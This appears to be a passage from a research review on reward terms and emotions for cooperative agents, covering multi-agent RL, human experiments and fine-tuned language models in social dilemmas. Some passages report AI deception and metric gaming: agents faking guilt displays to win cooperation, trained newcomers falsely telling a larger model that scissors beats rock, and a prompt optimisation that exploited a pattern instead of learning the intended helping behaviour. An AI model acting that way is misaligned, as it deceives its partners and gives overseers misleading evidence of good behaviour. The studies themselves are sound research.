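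The rescaled scores can also be misleading. None of the agents in version 2.0 learned to cooperate in Coins, but their scores looked excellent because random play did so badly. If random play earned −100, selfish agents earned 0, and the best agent in the comparison earned 5, the selfish agents would score 0.95, even if full cooperation would have earned 100.

Agapiou and colleagues conclude that, to do well across the whole benchmark, agents would need to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances, which a fixed *w* doesn't do.

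### Mixed populations of moral learners

The bots in Melting Pot don't learn during a test, so they can't discover new ways to exploit a cooperator. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied populations in which all agents keep learning and their rewards differ.

Sixteen agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent sees what all the others did in their last game, picks a partner and plays one round. One neural network learns whom to pick and another learns how to play. The selfish agents learn from the game reward. The others learn only from a moral reward, so their game reward has no direct effect on them:

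| Agent | Moral reward | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | sum of both players' game rewards | cooperate | cooperate |
| Norm-based | −5 for defecting on a partner that cooperated in its last game, otherwise 0 | cooperate | either |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the two rewards, divided by their sum | cooperate | defect |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | cooperate | cooperate |

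For the norm-based agent, a "cooperator" is a partner that cooperated last time, whatever it does next. Tennant and colleagues call this agent deontological, and the equality and kindness agents virtue-based. The norm-based penalty is a form of guilt after defection, and it depends on the partner. Each moral agent also has an antisocial counterpart, such as one that gets a reward of 5 each time it defects.

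Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Over 20 runs, about 70% of players cooperated by the end when the majority was utilitarian or kind, and about 60% when it was norm-based. Cooperation was lower still with an equality majority, because two players who both defect get equal payoffs, just as two who both cooperate do.

The norm-based agents cooperated almost all the time and earned the least game reward of any agent type. When they were in the majority, they tended to choose antisocial partners, which then defected on them. Tennant and colleagues explain that an agent penalized only for defecting on cooperators is least likely to be penalized when its partner has just defected.

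The size of this incentive follows from the settings. Each agent plays a random move 5% of the time, so an agent that always intends to cooperate still defects in 2.5% of games. These defections lower its moral reward by an average of 0.125 per game if its partner cooperated last time, but not if its partner defected. Being exploited doesn't lower its moral reward, so even this small difference is enough to make it prefer defectors.

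Partner selection can therefore make exploitation worse. In an earlier study of purely selfish agents, which Tennant and colleagues cite, the same kind of selection encouraged cooperation because every agent wanted a cooperative partner. Here, the victims chose defectors as partners. The norm-based and utilitarian populations each contained ten agents that learned to cooperate almost fully, so cooperation was probably lower with a norm-based majority because agents chose defectors more often, and defectors therefore played more games.

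Adding the game reward back would probably fix this. Against a partner that cooperated last time and does so again, the norm-based agent would then get 3 for cooperating and 4 − 5 = −1 for defecting. Against one that defected last time and does so again, it would get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It would therefore cooperate with cooperators, defect against defectors and prefer cooperators as partners. Tennant and colleagues plan to combine moral and selfish motives in later work but did not test the combination here.

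Leaving out the game reward also explains why smaller penalties made no difference to their overall results. Dividing an agent's entire reward by ten doesn't change which action is best, but the size of the penalty would matter if the agent also received the game reward.

The selfish agents mostly learned to defect. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training, since a utilitarian agent cooperates with them anyway. They cooperated close to 40% of the time when the majority were equality agents. An equality agent is rewarded for matching its partner's move but sees only the partner's previous move, so it has some reason to copy that one. This is roughly tit-for-tat, and it may have given the selfish agents an incentive to cooperate that the kinder agents did not.

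### Reciprocity

Reciprocity protects a cooperator by making its cooperation depend on the partner's. Against a frozen tit-for-tat agent, a selfish newcomer with discount factor γ can always cooperate, always defect or alternate between the two. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating beats always defecting when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} > 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which means γ > 1/2. It beats alternating, which earns 5 and 0 in turn, when γ > 2/3. A newcomer that cares enough about later rounds therefore learns to cooperate, and one that doesn't can exploit the agent for only one round at a time.

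Tit-for-tat is hard to apply in a game such as Cleanup, where cooperating takes many steps and agents are in different places. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) developed a reinforcement learning algorithm whose agents reciprocate in such games. When these agents learned alongside selfish ones, the wider group reached prosocial outcomes in both a two-player game and five-player dilemmas. The reciprocating agents' behavior depended strongly on what their partners did.

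These selfish partners were still learning, so they could respond to reciprocity by cooperating more. Reciprocity can limit an agent's losses against a partner with a fixed policy, like the bots in Melting Pot, but that partner can't learn from it during a test.

Reciprocity also becomes less effective when a partner's behavior is hard to read. An agent walking away from the apples in Cleanup might be going to clean the river or just exploring. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents each misread the other's last move with some small probability. One misreading starts a run of retaliation that only another misreading can end or change. In the long run each agent cooperates half the time, however rare the errors are, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. (Rarer errors only delay the decline, which may be enough in short episodes.)

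An agent can reduce this damage by sometimes forgiving what looks like a defection, but forgiveness also makes defecting more profitable. With a 5% chance of misreading each move, the trade-off is:

| Chance of forgiving | How often two such agents cooperate | Partner that always cooperates earns | Partner that always defects earns | Partner that alternates earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.85 | 1.20 | 2.48 |
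| 0.2 | 86% | 2.88 | 1.96 | 2.78 |
| 1/3 | 92% | 2.90 | 2.47 | 2.98 |

A patient selfish partner still does best by always cooperating at 0.2, but at one third it does better by defecting every other round. The forgiving agent is then exploitable, though much less than one that always cooperates.

Misreading would also affect LASE, the gifting algorithm, because it has to judge whether a partner's action was helpful.

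### When the reward scale changes

An agent may also receive rewards that differ from those in training, for example because a sensor has worn out or because a designer has moved the agent from a simulator to a machine that measures success in other units. A game's payoffs can all change while the game remains the same dilemma.

Whether a fixed social weight still works depends on what it multiplies. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the weight needed for an agent to cooperate with a cooperator is:

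| Social term | Condition | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | With payoffs 50, 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | beta > (T − R)/(T − S) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Empathic weighting | *w* > (T − R)/(R − S) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fixed penalty for defecting | penalty > T − R | 2 | 20 |

The first two terms are proportional to game rewards, so they grow with the temptation to defect. A fixed penalty of 5 is more than enough in the original game but far too small in the enlarged one. Adding the same constant to every payoff affects none of these conditions, but it does affect a target angle, which depends on ratios. If an agent gets 3 and the others average 1, the angle is 18°. If everyone gets 10 more, it becomes 40°.

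The proportional terms can still fail if the change affects only some agents. If an agent's own payoffs double while its partner's stay the same, it needs a beta above 0.57 instead of 0.4, or a *w* above 4/3 instead of 2/3. Demir and colleagues' normalised traces deal with differences between agents but can fail when everyone's rewards grow, because the gap between normalised traces stays the same size. In their prison example, beta had to exceed 1 with sentences in years, and would have to exceed 12 with the same sentences in months.

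Normalising the total reward during training doesn't fix a penalty that is too small compared with the temptation, because dividing the total by a constant shrinks the game reward and the penalty equally. Many algorithms normalise rewards to keep learning stable, and Agapiou and colleagues suspect that adding such a step explains why their simplest algorithm moved from last place to first.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested how well several methods work when rewards change. They trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and a twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 runs of 4,000 training rounds each. In different experiments, all rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of that size, jumped to at least ten times that size, or rose and fell while gradually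 fading.

One of the methods, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used to test it, T, R, P and S are 0, −1, −2 and −3, so a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile in a one-shot game, and MATE's tokens were worth exactly 1. MATE did well while rewards stayed constant, but when they changed, cooperation deteriorated in every case except Harvest with steadily growing rewards. Tokens that have become too small can explain the failures with larger rewards, but not those with shrinking rewards, where a token of 1 is more than the one-shot condition requires. That condition evidently misses something about how these agents learn, perhaps that the tokens begin to outweigh the game's own rewards.

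Inequity aversion also did poorly, probably because of its weights rather than the change in scale. Altmann and colleagues used an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05, which they took from Hughes and colleagues. By their own payoff table, beta must exceed 1/3 at every scale, so 0.05 was too small even before the scale changed. The high alpha couldn't make up for this through fines, as it did in the original Harvest, because the beam in their version deducts no reward. The experiment therefore shows that weights don't transfer well between games, but it provides little evidence about whether well-chosen weights would still work after a change of scale.

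### Incentives that adjust themselves

Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, has no weight to set. When a step goes at least as well as an agent expected, the agent reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the reported reward. The first agent adds the lowest reply it receives to the reward it learns from, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from the reward that it learns from.

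Suppose one agent defects on another and gets 5, while its partner gets 0 and has averaged 0. The reply is 0 − 5 = −5, so the defector learns from a reward of 0 and the cooperator from a reward of 5. Mutual cooperation still gives each of them 3 and mutual defection 1, so cooperation is dominant. More generally, a defector that reports its reward to a single cooperating partner ends up with that partner's average reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the replies by ten.

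Steady growth, decay and jumps in the rewards had little effect on cooperation with DRIVE. Cooperation dipped when fluctuating rewards came close to zero, where the dilemma almost disappears, and then recovered. All of these changes affected every agent equally, which is the only kind of change the theory covers.

DRIVE also depends on partners following its rules. A defector that never reports its reward keeps the full 5, and the cooperator is left with 0. Altmann and colleagues' table of cases shows that this defector escapes the penalty, though they argue that it loses the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. They acknowledge that no method based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that defects and stays silent.

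A selfish partner could do more harm by reporting its reward and ignoring the cooperator's reply. The cooperator would still add 5 to its learning signal each time the partner exploited it, more than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. If the exchange changes only the agents' learning signals and transfers no actual reward, such a partner could train the cooperator to prefer being exploited.

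## Experiments with human partners

Testing an agent against selfish newcomers can show that it is exploitable, but only experiments with people can show whether they would exploit it or want to play with it at all.

Experiments with human partners can give an agent two kinds of emotion. A motivating emotion changes the agent's objective, as every social term in a reward does. A displayed emotion is a facial expression or a sentence that doesn't affect the agent's choices. People see an agent's moves and displays but not its reward, so a motivating emotion can affect them only through the agent's moves. A display can affect them even if the moves stay the same.

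### Prosocial agents in Coins

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested a reward term that motivates the agent but isn't displayed to its partner. They trained agents in Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 and makes the other player lose 2. Selfish agents had a social value orientation of 0° and prosocial agents one of 45°. Above about 27°, the partner's loss outweighs the agent's gain in the agent's reward, so a prosocial agent does better by leaving its partner's coins alone.

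Each agent trained with copies of itself for 50 million steps. The selfish agents took coins of both colours, as in other Coins experiments. The prosocial agents learned more slowly but came to avoid coins that weren't their own colour. McKee and colleagues also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

They then ran three studies with 501 people in total:

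- In the first, 101 participants played twelve one-minute episodes, three with each of the four agents. They rated each agent's warmth and competence after every episode, and after every second episode they said which of the last two agents they preferred.
- In the second, 99 participants did the same, but every coin gave both players 2 extra points, so nobody could lose points.
- In the third, 301 participants played one episode with one agent and rated it. They then chose whether to play another episode with that agent or alone.

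Participants rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones. In the first study, the average warmth ratings were 2.52 for prosocial agents and 0.75 for selfish ones, on a five-point scale that apparently starts at 0. In the third study, after one minute of play, they were 2.14 and 0.79. In the first two studies, participants preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one, possibly because a clumsy agent takes fewer of their coins.

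The table shows how well three kinds of information predicted these preferences. The measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The third study used a different version of it, so the columns aren't directly comparable:

| Predictor | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the participant met | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
| Participant's score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
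| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |

In the third study, each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by 2.1, enough to raise a 50% probability to 68%. When McKee and colleagues modeled perceived warmth, perceived competence and score together, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 2.27 for warmth and 1.47 for score. Perceived competence had no significant effect on this choice. In the first two studies, participants slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent when perceived warmth was equal.

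Participants couldn't see their running score, so the results don't establish that people care more about kindness than about money. The screen showed only the last three coins that anyone had collected. With the settings used, about 18 coins appear in an episode, so the score also depends heavily on where they happen to land. Perceived warmth may reflect how often the agent took the participant's coins more accurately than the score does. Adding the number of coins taken as another predictor would help test this. Participants who liked an agent for some other reason may also have rated it as warmer. Neither problem affects the preference for prosocial over selfish agents.

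These studies measured which agents people preferred, not how often people took the agents' coins, so they don't show whether people cooperate more with prosocial agents. Exploiting a prosocial agent would have paid well, because it leaves its partner's coins alone whatever the partner does. With nine coins of each colour, a participant who collected all 18 would earn 18 points instead of 9, or 90 cents more in the first study. One participant wrote that a prosocial agent was "too nice" and that they had tried not to take many points from it. Another admitted to stealing coins because it was easy, and felt bad about it.

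### What people read into a face

An agent's emotional displays can change how much people cooperate with it, even when its strategy stays the same. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014) explain this through "reverse appraisal" in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*. An observer who sees both an event and the emotion it produced can infer the other person's goals. A smile after mutual cooperation suggests that the other player wanted to cooperate, while the same smile after exploiting somebody suggests the opposite.

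In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a virtual character that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat. One version of the character smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, and the other did the reverse. Participants cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first version and 23.8% with the second. Only the displays differed, so this is good evidence that displays alone can affect cooperation. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about 2 to 40 percentage points. No version had a blank face, so the first version's displays may have raised cooperation, the second's may have lowered it, or both.

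Written appraisals worked about as well as faces. In a second experiment, 926 people imagined a first round and rated how likely the character was to cooperate next, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the character had exploited them and showed no reaction, the average was 3.21. A regretful face raised it to 4.63, and a sentence in which the character disliked the outcome and blamed itself raised it to 5.02. People therefore seem to infer the other player's goals from its expression, rather than only taking on its mood.

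de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making*, used answers from 405 people to estimate the probability that a participant would expect cooperation in the next round:

| What had just happened | Blank face | Joy | Guilt | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 24% | 72% | – | – | – |
| Agent exploited participant | 25% | 18% | 67% | – | – |
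| Participant exploited agent | 38% | – | – | 24% | 22% |
| Both defected | 45% | 37% | – | 40% | – |

(A dash marks a combination that they didn't test.)

A guilty face after exploitation raises the estimate from 25% to 67%. An agent can show this face without having a guilt term, so one that maximizes only its own reward could use it to get another round of cooperation. The differences may be somewhat exaggerated, because each participant saw several faces after the same outcome and could compare them. That might explain why a blank face after mutual cooperation scored as low as 24%.

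Over a longer game, a partner's moves matter much more than its facial expressions. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people from an earlier experiment of the same design, in which the partner followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy over 20 rounds. The effect sizes for the human participants were 0.183 for strategy, 0.016 for the partner's stated reputation and 0.015 for its facial expressions. These are partial eta squared values, the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* similarly finds that a partner's expressions strongly affect how participants say they feel, while its past decisions strongly affect what they do.

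Emotional displays between people differ from those of artificial agents because the person showing an emotion may also feel it. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026), players of a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma saw an avatar that copied their partner's actual expressions, which helped pairs resume cooperating after a defection. An artificial agent's display carries the same information only if it is linked to the agent's later choices.

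### An appraisal-based agent

Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey (2019), in *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions*, tested an agent whose emotional displays came from an appraisal model. Their 117 participants played 25 rounds with the agent, a virtual woman called Aria. In each round, each player either gave two coins to the other player or took one coin, making the game a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

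In one condition, Aria's face and speech expressed emotions that suited the moves and the participant's chosen emoji. In another, she expressed random emotions, and in the third, none. The appraisal model also had "coping" rules for choosing her next move, but the participant's emotion never affected that choice. The rules amount to tit-for-two-tats, in which Aria takes only after the participant has taken twice in a row. She followed this strategy in all three conditions, so the experiment tested only the effect of the emotions she displayed.

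Participants rated Aria on two scales of humanness. *Human nature* covers traits such as warmth and emotionality, which distinguish people from machines. *Human uniqueness* covers traits such as rationality and maturity, which distinguish people from animals.

| Measure | Appropriate compared with no emotions | Appropriate compared with random emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | significantly higher | no significant difference |
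| Human uniqueness | no significant difference | significantly higher |
| Participants' cooperation | no significant difference | significantly higher |

The appraisal-based agent scored higher than each alternative on only one of the two humanness scales. Participants cooperated with it in about 3.7 more rounds out of 25 than with the random version, but the 95% interval runs from nearly zero to about seven. Ghafurian and colleagues conclude that meaningful emotions improved cooperation. The comparison with the emotionless agent doesn't support that, and random emotions may instead have made people trust Aria less. With about 39 people in each condition, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

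Participants who always gave earned 2 coins per round with Aria. They could have earned 2.5 by alternating between taking and giving, which would never have triggered retaliation, but they didn't know her strategy.

Ghafurian and colleagues also suggest, but did not build or test, a version in which emotions change the agent's reward. The agent would get an extra reward of 1 for cooperating when it feels hope, meaning that it expects cooperation, and no extra reward when it feels fear. With these payoffs, a bonus of exactly 1 would make the agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The bonus would have to be slightly larger for the agent to cooperate with partners it trusted and defect against the rest. A partner that defects once but shows regret would still produce hope, so it could fake regret to get another round of cooperation.

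### Cooperative language models as partners

Recent experiments mostly pair people with off-the-shelf language models, and follow-ups to the Coins studies that use newer trained prosocial learners are hard to find. The researchers did not add a social term to the models' rewards or vary an emotional display, so they tested neither kind of emotion. The experiments do show how people respond to a generous artificial partner.

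People may fail to prefer a more generous partner if they can't tell which partner treated them well. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants. In each round, a participant could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as it wished. In groups that mixed people with bots based on GPT-4o, and where nobody knew which was which, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. Participants still chose bots in 41% of rounds and people in 45%.

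The bots wrote much longer messages, and always choosing the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. Participants didn't learn to use this cue, and they credited the bots' generosity to human candidates. When Jiang and colleagues labelled the bots, participants avoided them at first but gradually came to prefer them. Designers who disclose that a prosocial agent is a bot may therefore have to accept that people will choose it less often at first.

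Other results suggest that people exploit cooperative agents less readily than the payoffs would allow. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2 in a laboratory. Cooperation was 49% without communication and 84% when players could chat before the first round. With chat, people tended to cooperate unconditionally with the model, whereas they tended to reciprocate with a human partner. The model started by cooperating and rarely defected first, so participants seldom lost anything by cooperating unconditionally.

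*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) varied both the bots' strategies and whether partners were described to participants as human or AI. In nearly half of all cases, participants expected cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated themselves, while in roughly 10% to 20% they expected cooperation and defected. Under either description, then, most people who expected cooperation returned it, but a minority defected, as a selfish newcomer would.

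### Short games and small payments

Participants are most likely to judge an unconditional cooperator favorably in a short game. In the third Coins study, they judged an agent after one minute, and their choice of partner affected only one further episode. In one minute, participants could notice that an agent left their coins alone, but perhaps not that it would keep doing so no matter what they took. Over many hours, some might start exploiting such an agent, and others might feel worse about taking its coins.

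Payments were small per decision, though not always per hour. In the first Coins study, participants earned $9.93 on average for about 22 minutes, or roughly $27 an hour, but each coin was worth 10 cents. Aria's partners received 70 cents plus 5 cents per point. In the 2014 face experiment, points only improved a participant's chance of winning a $100 lottery, and many of the later answers came from people who imagined playing a game rather than playing one. A slight feeling of guilt may be enough to make someone cooperate when it costs a few cents, but it might not be enough when more money is at stake.

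The participants are also a narrow group. The Coins studies used US residents who had completed at least 20 earlier studies on a paid research website, and Aria's partners were paid online workers in North America. Experienced participants may treat a dilemma as a familiar puzzle. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design made an AI seem more human, but its effect on trust differed between countries.

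None of these experiments varied both the agent's motive and its emotional display. A researcher could do this by having people play over several sessions with the selfish and the prosocial Coins agents, giving both agents the same guilty face in one condition and no face in another. If people stopped choosing the selfish agent with the guilty face after the first session, its behavior would have influenced them more than its face. If they kept choosing it, they would be vulnerable to agents that show concern but have no motive to act on it.

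## Social rewards in the training of language models

None of the language models that people played against had a social term in its reward. A designer can add one by fine-tuning a model on a game. The model reads a description of the situation and writes its move, and a program computes the subjective reward it learns from. Designers often penalize the model for drifting far from its original behavior, so some of that behavior can survive training.

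### Habits from earlier training

An agent in Cleanup starts out moving at random, but a language model already has tendencies to cooperate or defect before it receives any game reward. These tendencies can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played second in several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the original prompt, it cooperated 95% of the time with a player who had just defected. With a refined prompt, it did so 2% of the time, while its cooperation with players who had just cooperated hardly changed.

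Newer models also differ in how often they help another agent. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models choose between taking a small reward for themselves and giving up reward to reveal a hazard that only another agent faced. When helping raised the team's reward but lowered the model's own, Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when the payoff was just below its break-even point and always helped when it was just above. All three models correctly identified which option gave them more reward.

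Ordinary post-training can change these habits even without a social term in the reward. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of seven model lineages. Every post-trained version cooperated less when it could see more past rounds, and in six of the seven lineages the drop was larger than in the pretrained version. Such shifts strengthen the need for a control trained on the game reward alone.

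### Moral rewards in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, included such a control. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the payoff table and both players' previous moves. They left out the game's name, which the model might have recognised from its training data, and labelled cooperation "action1" and defection "action2". Any other answer earned −6.

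They tried four rewards, two of which they had already used in mixed populations of simple learners. The last two columns show how much more a model earns in a round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does in that round:

| Reward | Definition | Gain from defecting if the partner last cooperated | Gain from defecting if the partner last defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own points | 1 | 1 |
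| Norm-based | −3 for defecting on a partner that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | both players' points added together | −2 | −2 |
| Selfish plus norm | own points, with the same penalty of 3 | −2 | 1 |

Each model trained for 1,000 episodes, either against a tit-for-tat program or alongside a second model that was also learning. Tennant and colleagues ran each combination five times.

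The selfish models learned to defect almost always against tit-for-tat. This is a poor long-run policy, since always cooperating earns 3 points per round and always defecting earns 1. The training probably credits each answer only with the points from its own round, in which case defecting is credited with 1 point more than cooperating every time.

The utilitarian models learned to cooperate. The norm-based models stopped defecting against cooperators and began to cooperate more generally, although their reward did not depend on what they did after a defection.

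Models trained with the combined reward cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting on a cooperator. Two tit-for-tat players that start from random previous moves would do the same. They keep cooperating if both cooperated last, keep defecting if both defected, and otherwise take turns defecting. The combined reward therefore seems to have taught reciprocity, which neither the norm reward nor the game reward requires by itself. It might also prevent the exploitation that norm-based agents suffered in the mixed populations, but Tennant and colleagues didn't test this by training a selfish newcomer against the finished models.

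When two models learned together, the results were similar for the selfish and norm-based rewards, with slightly more defection for the other two.

They also tested whether a model could unlearn selfish play by training it on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more. Cooperation rose but stayed below that of models trained on the moral reward throughout. The retrained models had only half as much moral training, so it isn't clear whether selfish play is hard to unlearn or they just needed more time. The paper describes them as playing much like the purely moral models in later tests, but also reports that they fell further short of both moral standards.

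### Other games, labels and wordings

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models in four other games, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4" and a partner that moved at random. In every game, the norm-based models almost never defected on a partner that had just cooperated. After the partner defected, they mostly defected too.

The utilitarian models cooperated nearly all the time in every game, which looks like successful transfer until one works out what their reward would favour. The table gives the average total for both players, calculated from the payoffs:

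| Game | Total if the model always cooperates | Total if the model always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

(In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to match but prefer different moves. In Defective Coordination, matching on "defect" pays each player 4 and matching on "cooperate" pays each 1.)

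Maximizing the total payoff requires cooperating in the first three games and defecting in the last. The utilitarian models cooperated in the last game too, and so earned only a quarter of the possible total. Only this game can distinguish a model that maximizes the total from one that cooperates out of habit, and the result suggests habit. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models became biased towards cooperation because cooperating was always best in the training game.

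Other tests suggest that part of what the models learned was tied to particular words and positions. When "action1" was changed to mean defection and "action2" to mean cooperation, the selfish models looked moral because they kept choosing "action2". The moral models looked worse for the same reason. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect on the selfish models, though other reorderings made little difference.

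Some changes in wording also weakened the effect. The models behaved much as before when the prompt used sentences instead of a payoff table. They moved closer to random choice when it described cleaning a shared house with a flatmate, or named the Prisoner's Dilemma without giving the payoffs. Even then, the selfish models still leaned towards defection and the moral ones towards cooperation.

The training prompt makes it even harder to infer a motive. Every model's prompt included the question of which action it would take to get the highest possible score, even when the model's reward had little to do with its own score. A utilitarian model that answers "action1" may have learned to value its partner's points, or it may have learned to give a wrong answer to a question about maximizing its own score.

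Malenfant found a clear case in which training improved the outcome without producing the intended behavior, although it changed the model's prompt and not its weights. Before optimization, Muse Spark 1.1 had a team success rate of 22.2% and paid to reveal the hazard 51.1% of the time. After optimization, the success rate was 100%, but the model paid in only 0.3% of cases because the new prompt relied on the hazard always being the option that looked best. When Malenfant broke that pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one test and to zero in another.

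Researchers could make such shortcuts less useful by changing which label means cooperation between episodes, and by training on several games where different moves produce the highest total. Good choices in a new game would then be better evidence that the model had learned to choose moves by their effect on the total.

### Selfish training and summed rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having them play against themselves. They used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt by how far its return exceeds the average of similar attempts. With purely selfish rewards, every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and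 drifted down towards it, despite the models' initial cooperative habits.

The most revealing game is Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the stronger hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request. The pair scores highest when both are honest and the player with the stronger hand takes all the coins, which averages 50 points per player per round over many rounds. Selfish models learned to report their hands honestly but ask for all the coins anyway.

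Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, which is empathic weighting with *w* = 1. The table shows average points per round:

| Training | With its own kind | With selfishly trained models | What the selfish models earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

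Models trained on the summed reward scored nearly the maximum when paired with each other, but were badly exploitable, as the one-shot thresholds would suggest. Suppose a greedy partner has the stronger hand and asks for ten coins. If the other model also asks for ten, the pair gets 55 points, and if it asks for none, the pair gets 100. The summed reward therefore favours giving way. A model that gave way only with the weaker hand would still average 25 points against a greedy partner, so these models probably also gave way sometimes with the stronger hand.

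Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues favour, keeps each agent's reward selfish and changes how strongly training reinforces each action. The usual advantage of agent 1 at step $t$, $A_t^1$, becomes

$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where β is now a weight on the added term and has nothing to do with inequity aversion. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done recently compared with what it could expect. If it has done well, training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If it has done badly, training discourages them. Concern for the partner thus depends on how the game has gone, which a fixed *w* doesn't allow. Without the added term, the models earned 1.0 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff for mutual defection, compared with 2.96 with it.

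Piche and colleagues also ran a version of the newcomer test. They froze models trained with Advantage Alignment and trained selfish newcomers against them in Trust-and-Split, and the newcomers learned to cooperate. Newcomers trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, which had no special training and used low reasoning effort, learned to take most of the reward. Some of them claimed that scissors beats rock, and the larger model accepted it. Piche and colleagues did not run this test on the summed-reward models, but those models' scores against ready-made selfish models already show that defecting against them earns more reward.

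The reciprocal method isn't fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play. The models also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. The successful runs all used Qwen2.5 models in two-player games. Three attempts with Olmo 3 and the same settings broke down into malformed output.

No published experiment seems to have used reinforcement learning to train a language model on inequity aversion or expectation-based guilt. Inequity aversion would be a natural comparison for the summed reward, since in the one-shot game an inequity-averse agent stops cooperating with a known defector. The comparison wouldn't require new environments, because *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) already uses Cleanup and a version of Harvest with small language models.

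### Penalties for exploitability, collusion and outside harm

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, combined a model's own payoff *u* with three penalties:

$$J = u - \lambda_e e - \lambda_c c - \lambda_x x.$$

- Exploitability, *e*, is how much more hostile partners earn than the model, for example a partner that always defects.
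- Collusion, *c*, is how often the model joins a willing partner in harmful coordination, such as when both bid low in an auction.
- Externality, *x*, is harm outside the model's own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is how far the players' total falls short of the best possible total.

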